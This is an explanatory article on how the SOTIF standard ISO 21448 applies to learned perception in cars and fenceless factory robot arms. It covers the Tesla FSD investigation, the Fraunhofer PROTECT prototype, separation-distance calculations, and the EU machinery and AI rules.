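# Safety of the intended functionality (ISO 21448) for learned robot perception

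## What the safety of the intended functionality means

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of safety engineering that deals with machines that cause harm while working as their makers built them. The term comes from the car industry, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote its SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, only for road vehicles. The standard defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in a system's specification or limits in what its sensors and software can do (ISO, 2022). An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from electronics that malfunction. The difference matters for any robot that finds people and obstacles with a camera or a laser scanner, because the robot can miss somebody even when nothing in it is broken.

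In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-only driver assistance system that the driver must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises the concern that the system does not notice when glare or airborne dust has degraded its view, or warns the driver too late. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more recent incidents for study. The case was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), among many other things, which conditions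 of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise. The agency has stated concerns but has not ruled that a defect exists. Its account of the crashes describes problems with sun and dust and mentions no broken camera or crashed computer.

### Why ISO 26262 was not enough

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. An engineer who follows it asks, for instance, what happens if the brake controller sends a wrong command, then adds measures such as self-tests or a second processor against the hardware failures and software faults that could cause one. The method relies on the function being safe if it runs as designed, and ISO acknowledges this assumption in the introduction to 21448. The assumption is reasonable for stability control or airbags, because engineers have test methods they trust, and ISO excludes such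 functions from 21448. It is much weaker for a function that must identify what is on the road ahead from camera images.

The ISO working group behind ISO 26262 also took up this problem. Griessnig and Schnellbach (2017), in *Development of the 2nd Edition of the ISO 26262*, cite the group's SOTIF working draft of February 2017. Yoshida (2019), in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, described the aim as covering cars that get into trouble on the road even though their hardware complies with ISO 26262 and their software has no bugs. ISO published the first version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), as a "publicly available specification", a preliminary document that it can issue sooner than a full standard. This version mainly addressed driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of driving automation, where a human still watches the road. The full standard replaced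 it in June 2022. It extends to level 5, where the system drives everywhere without help, and adds a clause on what developers must do once customers are using the function.

Different problems with the same sensor can fall under different standards. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of sensor problems, assigns a firmware crash and a photodetector's loss of sensitivity to ISO 26262, and dirt on a radar's cover and light scattered by aerosols to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside involves both standards, while a sensor that drifts out of calibration with age can fall under either, depending on the safety analysis. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, but it has a separate standard because the remedies differ. The Tesla case suggests why they differ, since a second identical camera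 would help if the first one broke but would be exposed to the same sunlight.

### From a triggering condition to harm

A functional insufficiency can be in the specification or in the performance. The specification is insufficient when it is wrong or incomplete in a way that contributes to dangerous behaviour. ISO gives the example of a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits that sign. Performance is insufficient when a technical limit, such as the limited range of a sensor, contributes to dangerous behaviour. Either kind of insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of the scene or of the way people use the system.

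Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, trace the chain from triggering condition to hazardous behaviour using an object detector that misses an obstacle. Suppose a car under automatic speed control approaches a pale van that has stopped in its lane, with low sun behind the van. The sun and the pale paint together are the triggering condition. They activate a performance insufficiency in the detector, whose detection rate drops when contrast is poor, and the van disappears from the detector's output. ISO calls this kind of error, within one element of the system, an output insufficiency. The planning software treats the lane as empty and maintains the car's speed. The car then fails to brake when it should, which is hazardous behaviour, a term ISO defines at the level of the whole vehicle.

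Hazardous behaviour creates a hazard, which here is the potential for a collision. If the van had been standing on the hard shoulder, the same missed detection would have hurt nobody. Because the van blocks the lane, the car is in a hazardous event. Even then, harm follows only if nobody gains control of the situation, because the driver may brake in time or the van may pull away.

Czarnecki, at the University of Waterloo, and Kuwajima, at the car supplier DENSO, mainly criticise the standard for leaving time out of its chain. One missed detection in one camera frame rarely matters, since the car can brake slightly harder a moment later, but a run of misses may leave no room to recover. At 90 km/h and thirty frames a second, a car moves about 0.8 metres between frames, and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared stops it in 39 metres. If the detector misses the van for a single frame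 at a distance of 80 metres, the car can still stop in time. If it keeps missing the van until 30 metres, which is sixty frames in a row, the car hits the van at about 43 km/h even with full braking. The average detection rate over a test set cannot distinguish scattered misses from clustered ones, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima want developers to specify hazardous patterns of error, such as a total time without detection during an approach.

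The chain also applies to false alarms. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the danger is a rear-end collision if another driver is following too closely.

People can contribute to harm by triggering dangerous behaviour or by failing to correct it. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a city may trigger it directly, because the function cannot handle stop signs. ISO treats such foreseeable misuse as a possible triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep can no longer correct the system's errors. In an ISO example, a camera monitors the driver for inattention. Harm then occurs only if the driving function goes wrong, the driver is inattentive, and the camera misses the inattention, which needs its own triggering condition. In its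 letter to Tesla, NHTSA raises the related concern that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what the system could handle. The standard excludes deliberate tampering and cyberattacks.

### The four scenario areas

In ISO's usage, a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, such as the whole approach to the van. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the usual numbering of the four resulting categories.

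| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers work to shrink areas 2 and 3. When a test drive or an accident reveals that low sun hides pale vans, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. Developers can then move it to area 1 by improving the detector or adding a radar, or keep the system from encountering it by stopping the function from running in low sun. A scenario's area depends on the system and its version, so a software update can move it back.

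Dealing with area 2 is ordinary engineering, though it can be laborious, because the developers can list the scenarios in it. Area 3 is harder because nobody can list its contents or measure its size. A long test without incident may mean that the area is small or that the test missed the scenarios in it. Simulation helps to some extent. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that builds layouts with occlusion, clutter and narrow passages for a simulated autonomous vehicle or robot.

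*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* counts a layout as a triggering condition if the navigation software breaks a safety constraint at any moment while the layout runs. The tool then flags an area 3 scenario and stores the layout so that engineers can repeat it. The scenario is now known, so it actually belongs to area 2. A simulator can find only what it can represent, so one with no model of glare on a lens will never find the van in the sun.

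### The clauses in order

Clauses 5 to 13 of ISO 21448 set out the work to be done. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, summarises each clause.

Clause 5 requires a specification and design that state what the function does, which sensors it uses, and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it has to work. Under Clause 6, the developers identify how the vehicle could behave dangerously, without yet examining the causes, and they must look beyond the operational design domain. They may drop a behaviour from the analysis only if every hazard it could cause is either generally controllable or harmless. Unintended braking stays in because it could cause a collision from behind, which is neither generally controllable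 nor harmless. For the remaining behaviours, the developers set acceptance criteria, in words or numbers, for the risk they will tolerate.

Under clause 7, the developers look for causes by searching the specification, sensors and algorithms for possible insufficiencies and for conditions that could trigger them. They then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it is not, they follow clause 8 and improve a component, restrict the function (for example, by lowering the top speed in low sun) or hand control to the driver. The process then starts again from the specification.

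Under clause 9, the developers plan the testing. They choose their methods and turn each acceptance criterion into validation targets, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour, and they must justify both the methods and the targets. Clause 10 covers tests of the known scenarios, first on the sensors, the planning algorithms and the actuators, then on the whole system. Under clause 11, the developers must also show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the criteria. ISO recommends exploratory driving in the real world and long-term fleet tests for this. In the 2021 draft that ISO circulated for a vote, area 2 and area 3 were mentioned in the headings of clauses 10 and 11. If any of these steps fails, the developers return to clause 8.

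Clause 12 calls for a review of all this work and an argument that the system has achieved SOTIF, which supports a recommendation for or against release. Clause 13 requires a process for monitoring the system in the field after release.

ISO 21448 prescribes many activities but few results. ISO describes the document as "a general argument framework and guidance". It lists several principles for deciding how much risk is acceptable, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable or ensuring that the function prevents more harm than it causes, and developers may choose among them or use their own. It also sets no general amount of testing, and Betschinske and colleagues find no wide agreement on one. They reviewed methods for reducing test driving and concluded that none could fully replace it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima object that clause 7 calls for analysing the system's architecture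 for insufficiencies but gives no concrete method. Two companies can therefore follow every clause and release products with quite different levels of risk, as long as each justifies its choices. This is defensible in a standard that covers systems from emergency braking to driverless taxis, but compliance alone is weak evidence of how safe a product is.

ISO lists the 2022 text as due for revision, and a second edition is under way. The working group that maintains ISO 26262 began the work on 14 October 2025, according to the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Road vehicles*. The project reached the working draft study stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's project data. The scope on record for the new edition keeps the 2022 wording and covers only road vehicles in series production. Another ISO committee is drafting a separate document, *Earth moving machinery — Safety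 of the intended functionality*.

### Why learned perception fits the idea

Learned perception is detection or classification by a model trained on data instead of programmed with rules. ISO 21448 covers such models. A table of hazard causes in its introduction assigns the functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence to this standard.

When a trained detector misses a pedestrian, the processor has usually computed the trained model's score correctly, but the score is too low. A search for faults will find nothing, because every part of the system has worked as designed. The miss results from a performance limit. Patel and colleagues trace such limits to biased or incomplete training data, poor generalisation to new situations, and inconsistent outputs for similar inputs.

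The specification is harder to write. An engineer can require a car to brake for any pedestrian in its path, but nobody can define in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, which is why engineers use a trained model. The training examples stand in for the missing definition, and if they include hardly any crouching people, no document shows the gap. If the model then misses a crouching person, this could be argued to be a failure of either specification or performance. The answer changes little, since ISO 21448 counts both as functional insufficiencies and the rest of the chain is the same.

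ISO 21448 suits learned perception less well in clause 7, where developers are meant to find triggering conditions by analysis. They can predict from optics that low sun will wash out a camera image, but no comparable theory lets them predict which coat or posture will make a neural network miss a person. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that an obstacle's colour may or may not be responsible for a particular missed detection, and with a trained model it takes experiments to find out. Developers therefore have to rely more on the clause 11 tests for unknown scenarios, but the standard does not specify how much of this testing is needed. ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which adds guidance on how to develop and check such models.

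### Safety functions and their ratings

Robots come under machinery standards, which define a safety function as a function of a machine whose loss would immediately raise the risk, such as stopping when a person comes near. ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, rates how reliably a control system performs such a function, using performance levels from a to e, where e is the strictest. Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities of dangerous failure per hour. For level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, the range is from one in ten million to one in a million. The IEC 61508 family of standards rates reliability with safety integrity levels, or SILs, from 1 to 4, and SIL 2 covers the same range as performance level d. Carmakers use ISO 26262, which has levels from A to D and a class below them called QM, for "quality management".

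All of these ratings belong to functional safety, and a low rating does not rule out a SOTIF hazard. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm examine what happens if a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads switches on by mistake. The functional safety analysis rated the hazard QM, on the grounds that the driver stays responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis found that the mistake could cause severe injuries and was not simple to control, and that a flaw in what the perception model had learned could cause it.

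A robot whose stopping function has a high safety rating can still fail to stop for someone when nothing is broken. At performance level d, for example, the control system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. But if people walk up to the robot ten times an hour and its working detector misses one approach in ten thousand, the robot will fail to stop for someone about once in a thousand hours, which is a thousand times the upper limit on dangerous failures for level d.

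## A factory robot arm that watches for people with a camera

Factory robot arms usually work behind fences or light barriers, and an arm that shares its space with people often has to run much slower than it could. Two German research institutes, Fraunhofer IKS and Fraunhofer IGCV, are trying to remove the fence without giving up speed in a joint project called PROTECT. Cameras cover the floor around a robot arm, and a trained detector finds people in the images. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype with three zones. The arm runs at full speed while people stay in the outer zone, slows when somebody enters the middle one and stops when somebody enters the inner one.

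The arm does not slow down in any zone for automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that carry goods around a factory. This exception is the main reason the project needs learned perception. A light barrier stops the arm for both carts and people, but a system that can distinguish them lets the arm keep working while carts bring parts. The exception also adds a danger that a light barrier does not have, because the arm will continue at full speed beside anyone the detector misclassifies as a cart.

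PROTECT is still a prototype. At the end of 2025 the researchers presented it in Augsburg to machine builders, robotics and sensor specialists, and the inspection organisation TÜV. Fraunhofer IKS still calls the safety of AI components an open issue.

### What the researchers built and measured

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026), the project's white paper, describes a laboratory that imitates a production hall, with a robot arm in the middle. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so that two can still see a person when something blocks the third. A publicly available type of learned object detector draws boxes around people and carts. A conventional motion detection program runs beside it as a fallback, on the reasoning that a person the detector fails to recognise will usually still move.

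The researchers took their development process from ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's companion document on AI, because they found nothing comparable for machinery. They also used the car industry's concept of an operational design domain. Theirs sets a person's walking speed at 1.6 metres per second and hand or arm speed at 2 metres per second.

The top requirement for the arm is that a forceful collision with a person must be improbable. The detector must therefore have a "sufficiently low" rate of missed people, defined as performance level b, which has an upper limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. In a test on 2,520 frames in which people appeared 7,532 times, the detector missed 1,897 of those appearances, or about 25%.

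The researchers filled the test set with hard cases, such as people behind obstacles or under full-body coverings, so the figure does not describe an ordinary shift. It also covers only the detector. Kurzidem and colleagues give no miss rate for the detector and motion detection combined, although the arm's safety depends on the combination.

The researchers found three kinds of dangerous situations. Some people were partly or wholly out of a camera's view, for instance behind a box they were carrying. The researchers rely on the extra cameras to detect them. Others were in an unusual pose, such as bending down to tie a shoe, while the usual training images mostly show people standing or walking. For these poses, the researchers rely on motion detection. Others wore clothing that changed their outline, such as a fire protection suit, for which the researchers recommend more varied training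 images.

### The nine-frame argument

A miss rate of one in four is far above the required one in 100,000, so Kurzidem and colleagues propose combining frames. If the detector misses a person in one frame with probability 0.2518, and frames are independent, it misses the same person in nine consecutive frames with probability 0.2518⁹, or about four in a million. They conclude that nine frames satisfy the requirement.

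The comparison mixes units, because four in a million is a probability per group of nine frames, while the limit for level b is a rate per hour. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 4,000 groups an hour. If somebody were constantly in the inner zone, the system would miss a whole group about once in 61 hours. Even if people were there only 1% of the time, the rate would be 16 times the limit. With somebody always present and the rest of the argument unchanged, the researchers would need groups of fifteen frames to meet the limit.

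The assumption that the detector's errors are independent from one frame to the next is a bigger problem. Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge in the white paper that the calculation holds only if the detector has no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies, and they describe the insufficiencies they found. A worker who takes five seconds to tie a shoe appears in fifty frames in nearly the same pose, and a detector that misses the pose once will probably miss it in most of them. If the pose alone determined the outcome, combining nine frames would not help, and the miss rate would stay at one in four. The true miss rate for this detector is between one in four and four in a million, and the researchers would have to test it on continuous recordings to find it.

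Performance levels are also an odd measure here, since they cover faults, and a detector may overlook a crouching worker without having a fault. Using the same number for faults and missed detections is reasonable from the worker's point of view, but meeting it for missed detections doesn't show that the system meets it for faults, so the developers would have to show that separately.

### ISO 12100 with the SOTIF steps attached

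ISO 12100 is the general standard for assessing and reducing machinery risks, and Kurzidem and colleagues treat it as the starting point for any factory machine. An engineer who follows it begins with the machine's limits: what it is for, who uses it and how they might misuse it, how much space it needs and how long it will last. For the PROTECT arm, these limits include trained workers who walk freely through the area and may carry tool boxes.

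The engineer then identifies the hazards. The arm could hit somebody, or crush a hand between its gripper and a fixture. Next comes an estimate of the risk from each hazard, which combines the severity of the injury with its probability. The probability depends on how often people are near the arm, how likely the dangerous event is and whether the person could still get out of the way. If the evaluation shows that the risk is too high, the engineer has to reduce it in a fixed order:

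1. Inherently safe design, such as a lighter arm, a lower top speed or a loading station out of the arm's reach.
2. Safeguards, such as fences, light barriers and sensors that stop the arm.
3. Information for the user, such as warnings and training.

After each measure the engineer repeats the assessment and checks whether the measure has created new hazards.

The camera system is a safeguard, so it belongs to step 2. Unlike a self-driving car, which needs perception to drive at all, a fenced arm could do its job without perceiving people. ISO 21448 therefore becomes useful mainly once the engineer has chosen the camera and has to decide how much risk it removes. The steps of the two standards line up as follows.

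| ISO 12100 | For the arm | What attaches from ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the machine | Reach, speed, lighting, carts, trained workers on foot | Clause 5: specification and operational design domain |
| Hazard identification | Impact and crushing | Clause 6: hazardous behaviour, such as moving with a person in the inner zone. Clause 7: insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind it |
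| Risk estimation | Severity, exposure, likelihood, chance of escape | Clause 6: severity and controllability |
| Risk evaluation | Whether the risk is low enough | Clause 6: acceptance criteria. Clause 7: judgement of the system's response |
| Risk reduction in three steps | Weaker arm, then camera and zones, then training | Clause 8: improvement or restriction of the function |
| Repeated assessment after each measure | Whether the arm stops for people in tests | Clauses 9 and 10: test plan and tests of known scenarios |
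| No counterpart | | Clause 11: evidence about unknown scenarios |
| Record of the assessment | Technical file | Clause 12: safety argument and decision on release |
| No counterpart, though accident history feeds into a new assessment | | Clause 13: monitoring in the field |

Most SOTIF work fits into the ISO 12100 procedure for machinery, but some of it has to be added. The procedure starts with a list of hazards and ends when the engineer has dealt with each one. It has no category for dangerous scenarios that nobody has listed, and no step in which testers search for them. Its "hazardous event" is close to what ISO 21448 calls hazardous behaviour, but the engineer does not have to work out which poses or clothes would make a fault-free sensor miss a person. ISO 12100 also sets no validation target. A tester can walk up to the arm twenty times, see it stop each time and record that the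 safeguard works. The standard does not address the statistical question of how many approaches would be enough.

ISO 21448 also has a gap, because it does not rank the remedies in clause 8. A developer who learns that the detector misses crouching people may collect more images of crouching people and test again. An engineer bound by ISO 12100 must first consider whether a miss could be made harmless, for example by limiting the arm's speed and force so that a collision causes no injury. Such limits protect the crouching worker and also people in scenarios that nobody has thought of. ISO 12100's order of priority therefore makes up for part of what the standard lacks on unknown scenarios. However, the limits make the arm slow and weak, which PROTECT is meant to avoid.

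### From trigger to harm

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one method for the search that clause 7 requires. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the system as controllers that send commands, and uses four guide phrases to check how each command could be dangerous. The controller might not give the command, give it when it should not, give it too early or too late, or end it too soon or hold it too long. The analyst looks for causes only after this check. The method suits learned perception because it can find hazards that arise when no part has broken.

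The PROTECT arm's most important command is "stop", and the table applies the guide phrases to it. Three of the triggers (the crouching worker, the protective suit and the carried box) come from the white paper's findings. The other three follow from the layout of the cell.

| Error in the command | Trigger | Insufficiency | Path to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop not given | A worker crouches in the inner zone to tie a shoe | The detector learned mostly from images of upright people | The arm keeps moving and hits the worker's head |
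| Stop not given | A worker in a fire protection suit stands still to read a display | The detector does not recognise the suit, and the motion program finds no movement | The arm swings to its next position and strikes the worker |
| Stop not given | A worker walks close behind a cart | The detector merges the two and labels them as one cart | The arm stays at full speed and hits the worker when the cart moves off |
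| Stop given too late | A worker carries a large box towards the arm | The box hides the worker until the last few steps | The arm is still braking when the worker's hand reaches the gripper |
| Stop ended too soon | A worker leans behind a fixture to free a jammed part | All three cameras lose the worker and the software treats the zone as empty | The arm restarts and crushes the worker's hand against the fixture |
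| Stop given too late | A worker runs to catch a falling part | The specification assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s | The detector works as specified, but the worker reaches the arm before it stops |

The problem with the running worker is an insufficient specification, which no amount of training data will fix. The worker behind the fixture is the easiest to protect, because machine builders already use restart interlocks, which keep a machine stopped until somebody presses a reset button from a place with a clear view. However, the arm then waits for a button press after every visit, which loses some of the production time that the camera system was supposed to save.

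The fallback is difficult to apply to the worker behind the cart because motion detection alone cannot tell a cart from a person. If any movement in the inner zone stops the arm, carts will stop it too, and the camera loses its advantage over a light barrier. If the software ignores movement wherever the detector has recognised a cart, the fallback no longer covers a person whom the detector has mistaken for a cart or who is walking right beside one. Kurzidem and colleagues do not explain which output takes priority when the detector and motion detection disagree, and the worker's safety in this scenario depends on that choice.

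The guide phrase for a command given without need covers false alarms. If the detector mistakes a jacket on a hook for a person and stops the arm ten times a shift, it does no direct harm, but it gives the staff a reason to cover a camera or switch the system off. ISO 12100 requires engineers to consider this incentive to defeat safeguards that interrupt work. Lowering the detector's threshold until it misses almost nobody therefore adds a risk, because it also causes more false alarms.

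STPA doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, and it produces only those the analysts can imagine. Glare, dust and shiny surfaces would add rows to the table for any camera. The table still gives the developers tests they can stage with a cart, a box and a protective suit.

### How far from the arm detection has to begin

A detector that finds everybody is still useless if it finds them too late. ISO 13855 is the standard for how far from a danger a safeguard has to be, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the current edition, published in 2024:

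S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the distance between the danger and the edge of the detection zone. K is the person's approach speed. T is the time from when a person enters the zone until the machine stops. DDS is the allowance for how far a person can reach past the safeguard before it reacts. Controls, Drives & Automation explains that DDS replaces the term C in the older edition, and engineers now calculate it from how far a person can reach over, under and through the protective field. Z covers supplements, such as one for measurement error.

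Suppose the camera and its software take 0.2 seconds to report a person and the arm takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, K × T is 1.6 × 0.7, or 1.12 metres. Adding an assumed 1.2 metres for reach and 0.1 metres for measurement error gives an S of 2.42 metres.

This calculation assumes that the detector finds the person in the first frame. If it takes ten frames a second and misses the person in five of them in a row, the person walks another 0.8 metres in that half second. The distance of 2.42 metres doesn't allow for this, so the person can reach the danger while the arm is still moving. An engineer who wants to tolerate five missed frames has to add the 0.8 metres to S, which makes it 3.22 metres.

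The nine-frame argument also requires a larger separation distance S. If the system may take until the ninth frame to detect a person, it may miss eight frames, which adds 1.28 metres to S and brings it to 3.70 metres. Groups of fifteen frames add 2.24 metres. For an arm with a reach of 0.9 metres and a circular stopping zone around it, the zone covers about 35 square metres with no missed frames, 53 with five and 66 with eight. Combining nine frames increases the detector's calculated reliability but nearly doubles the floor area in which a person stops the arm.

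The arm also moves during the missed frames. Pilz notes that the 2024 edition requires engineers to include any movement of the danger relative to the person after the safeguard reacts. Measuring S from the edge of the arm's full reach covers this movement. If the software instead measures from the arm's current position, an arm approaching the person at 1 metre per second closes the gap by another half metre in five frames.

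Missed frames could be counted in the formula as extra response time in T or as a supplement in Z, and the sum is the same either way. Safety laser scanners provide a precedent for using T. They can wait for several scans to confirm an object before they react, and engineers add the extra scans to the response time. But a scanner waits for a fixed number of scans, whereas a learned detector can miss any number of frames in a row. The engineer therefore has to choose a number of missed frames to allow for and show that longer runs are rare enough. Czarnecki and Kuwajima made the same point about cars. The distance calculation then depends on a claim that needs a validation target.

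### What ISO 10218 and EU law require

ISO (2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the sensors around it. The foreword to Part 1 lists cybersecurity, clearer functional safety requirements and a division of robots into two classes among the main changes. The foreword lists no changes on AI, and the table of contents has no heading for AI, though it has one for speed and separation monitoring, the general name for what PROTECT does. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, so a developer who follows it does not need to plan for young children.

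A learned detector that stops an arm therefore has to meet the rules for any other safety function. In *Key Analysis of ISO 10218 Industrial Robot Safety Requirements* (2026), the testing company SGS counts about thirty safety functions in Part 1 of the standard and notes that manufacturers must evaluate them for a performance level or a safety integrity level. For AI in a safety function, SGS points to ISO 5469, on functional safety and AI, and ISO 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems. ISO 5469 is a technical report, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. Kurzidem and colleagues similarly concluded that the machinery standards as a whole hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software, with little advice on how to meet them. They hoped ISO/IEC TS 22440 would help, but it was still unfinished in April 2026.

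The new robot classes also affect whether performance level b, the white paper's choice, is strict enough. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, level b is usual for Class I, which contains very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. Stricter levels apply to Class II, which covers the great majority of industrial robots. The limit for level d is ten times tighter than the level b limit that Kurzidem and colleagues tried to meet. Their target would suit a small, weak arm, the kind that least needs a camera to protect people.

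Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery will replace the Machinery Directive in the European Union on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. This definition does not distinguish between a broken camera and a working one that misses a person, so it does not clearly separate functional safety from SOTIF.

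Under the strictest rule, a manufacturer may not certify certain products alone. The summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of these products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Whether this includes a detector that stops learning before it leaves the factory is disputed. In ordinary English a frozen model does not evolve, but Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that behaviour learned during training counts too. The Regulation's own criteria give this reading some support. Under those criteria, the strict list is for products with a serious inherent risk and some further problem, such as missing harmonised standards or uncertain methods of risk assessment, and a frozen person detector has both of those problems. The consultancy's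 interpretation is not binding, and a manufacturer who wants certainty would do well to involve an outside assessor anyway.

Annex III of the Regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data on safety-related decisions and to keep the data for a year, so that authorities can check conformity.

The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in 2026, before it had begun to apply. Without the change, a person detector for machinery would have come under both that Regulation and the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Council of the European Union (2026) cited the risk of overlap as the reason for a change. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk regime. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's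 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only the classification rule in Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act still apply to such products without further conditions.

The European Commission now has to add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, accuracy, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires these additions to apply by 2 August 2028. The monitoring requirements would give machinery law something close to clause 13 of ISO 21448. Until there are harmonised standards for AI under the machinery rules, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act, and its product will be presumed to conform.

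That leaves more than eighteen months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the new AI requirements. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) call this a limbo for workers. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record to show the driver or a safety representative why. Their concern is fair, but "limbo" overstates the gap. The Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full from January 2027, as EUROGIP points out, and even before the amendment, the AI Act's own rules for products of this kind were not due until August 2027. The duty to keep records for a year may also cover the forklift, depending again on what "self-evolving" means, but the records would be for the authorities, and the duty would not give the driver a right to see them.

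### A certified arm without a fence

PROTECT is a prototype, but Mantis Robotics already sells an arm designed to work without fences, the MR-1. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* (2026) reported its certification in February. According to Werner's *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot*, the certifier SGS Fimko approved the arm under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Mantis says the arm has 47 safety functions, all at performance level d.

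Mantis markets the MR-1 as "Physical AI", and Leonida (2026), in *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety*, writes that the robot uses artificial intelligence for three-dimensional awareness of its surroundings. Neither article connects the AI to the certificate. Both describe the detection system as "range-based", which suggests that it measures the distance to nearby objects. An arm that slows down for any approaching object does not need to recognise people, so its safety functions could work without a trained model. The public descriptions do not show whether the certificate covers a learned component, and they give no reason to assume that it does.

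The MR-1 is thus weak evidence that learned person detection can be certified. It does show that a manufacturer can remove the fence by solving an easier problem than PROTECT's, although the arm then slows down for carts as well as people. The arm's speed is another reason to prefer direct measurement. The MR-1 has a reach of 0.9 metres and a top speed of 10 metres per second, so it could cover its whole reach between two frames of a camera that takes ten a second.

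The MR-1's level d rating does not measure what share of approaching people its working sensors detect. The same caution applies to the SR-1, another system for working without fences. University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026) lists what the SR-1's certification checks: whether the system can prevent dangerous physical harm, what happens if a sensor, controller or safety function fails, whether it fails safely, and whether it meets electrical and mechanical requirements. Only the first check could cover a working sensor that misses someone. For that check, a certifier needs a measure of what the sensor can detect and under which conditions, which IEC 62998 covers.

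## IEC 62998: the machinery standard for sensors that protect people

IEC 62998 is a series of documents about sensors that stop or slow a machine when a person comes near. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published Part 1, which sets the requirements, in 2019. Part 2 gives worked examples, and Part 3 gives guidance on sensor technologies and algorithms. None of them is a full International Standard yet. Part 1 is a technical specification, which IEC publishes when a subject is still developing or its members can't yet agree.

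### A gap between the older standards

Factories had certified light curtains and laser scanners long before 2019, and the manufacturers of these sensors follow IEC 61496. In *Safety of machinery* (2019), better known as IEC TS 62998-1, IEC calls the guidance in IEC 61496 clear but limited. IEC 61496 deals with specific technologies such as optical sensors, assumes typical indoor industrial conditions, and uses objects that represent adult body parts by their shape and reflectivity.

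The maker of a radar for a delivery robot, or of a camera that distinguishes people from carts, had to use general functional safety standards such as ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 instead. These apply to any technology, but IEC warns that they give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect the specified object in certain environmental conditions. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, a 2016 paper on field robots, hypothesized that safety levels do not apply directly to detection algorithms, because the requirements concern functional safety and not performance. The researchers used a separate agricultural standard for detection performance.

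Stubenrauch and Sixt (2014), in *Changes to IEC 61496 and EN 61496-1*, explain that neither a performance level (PL) nor a safety integrity level (SIL) fully covers what even a light curtain must be able to do. The revised IEC 61496 therefore specified which type of device suits which rating.

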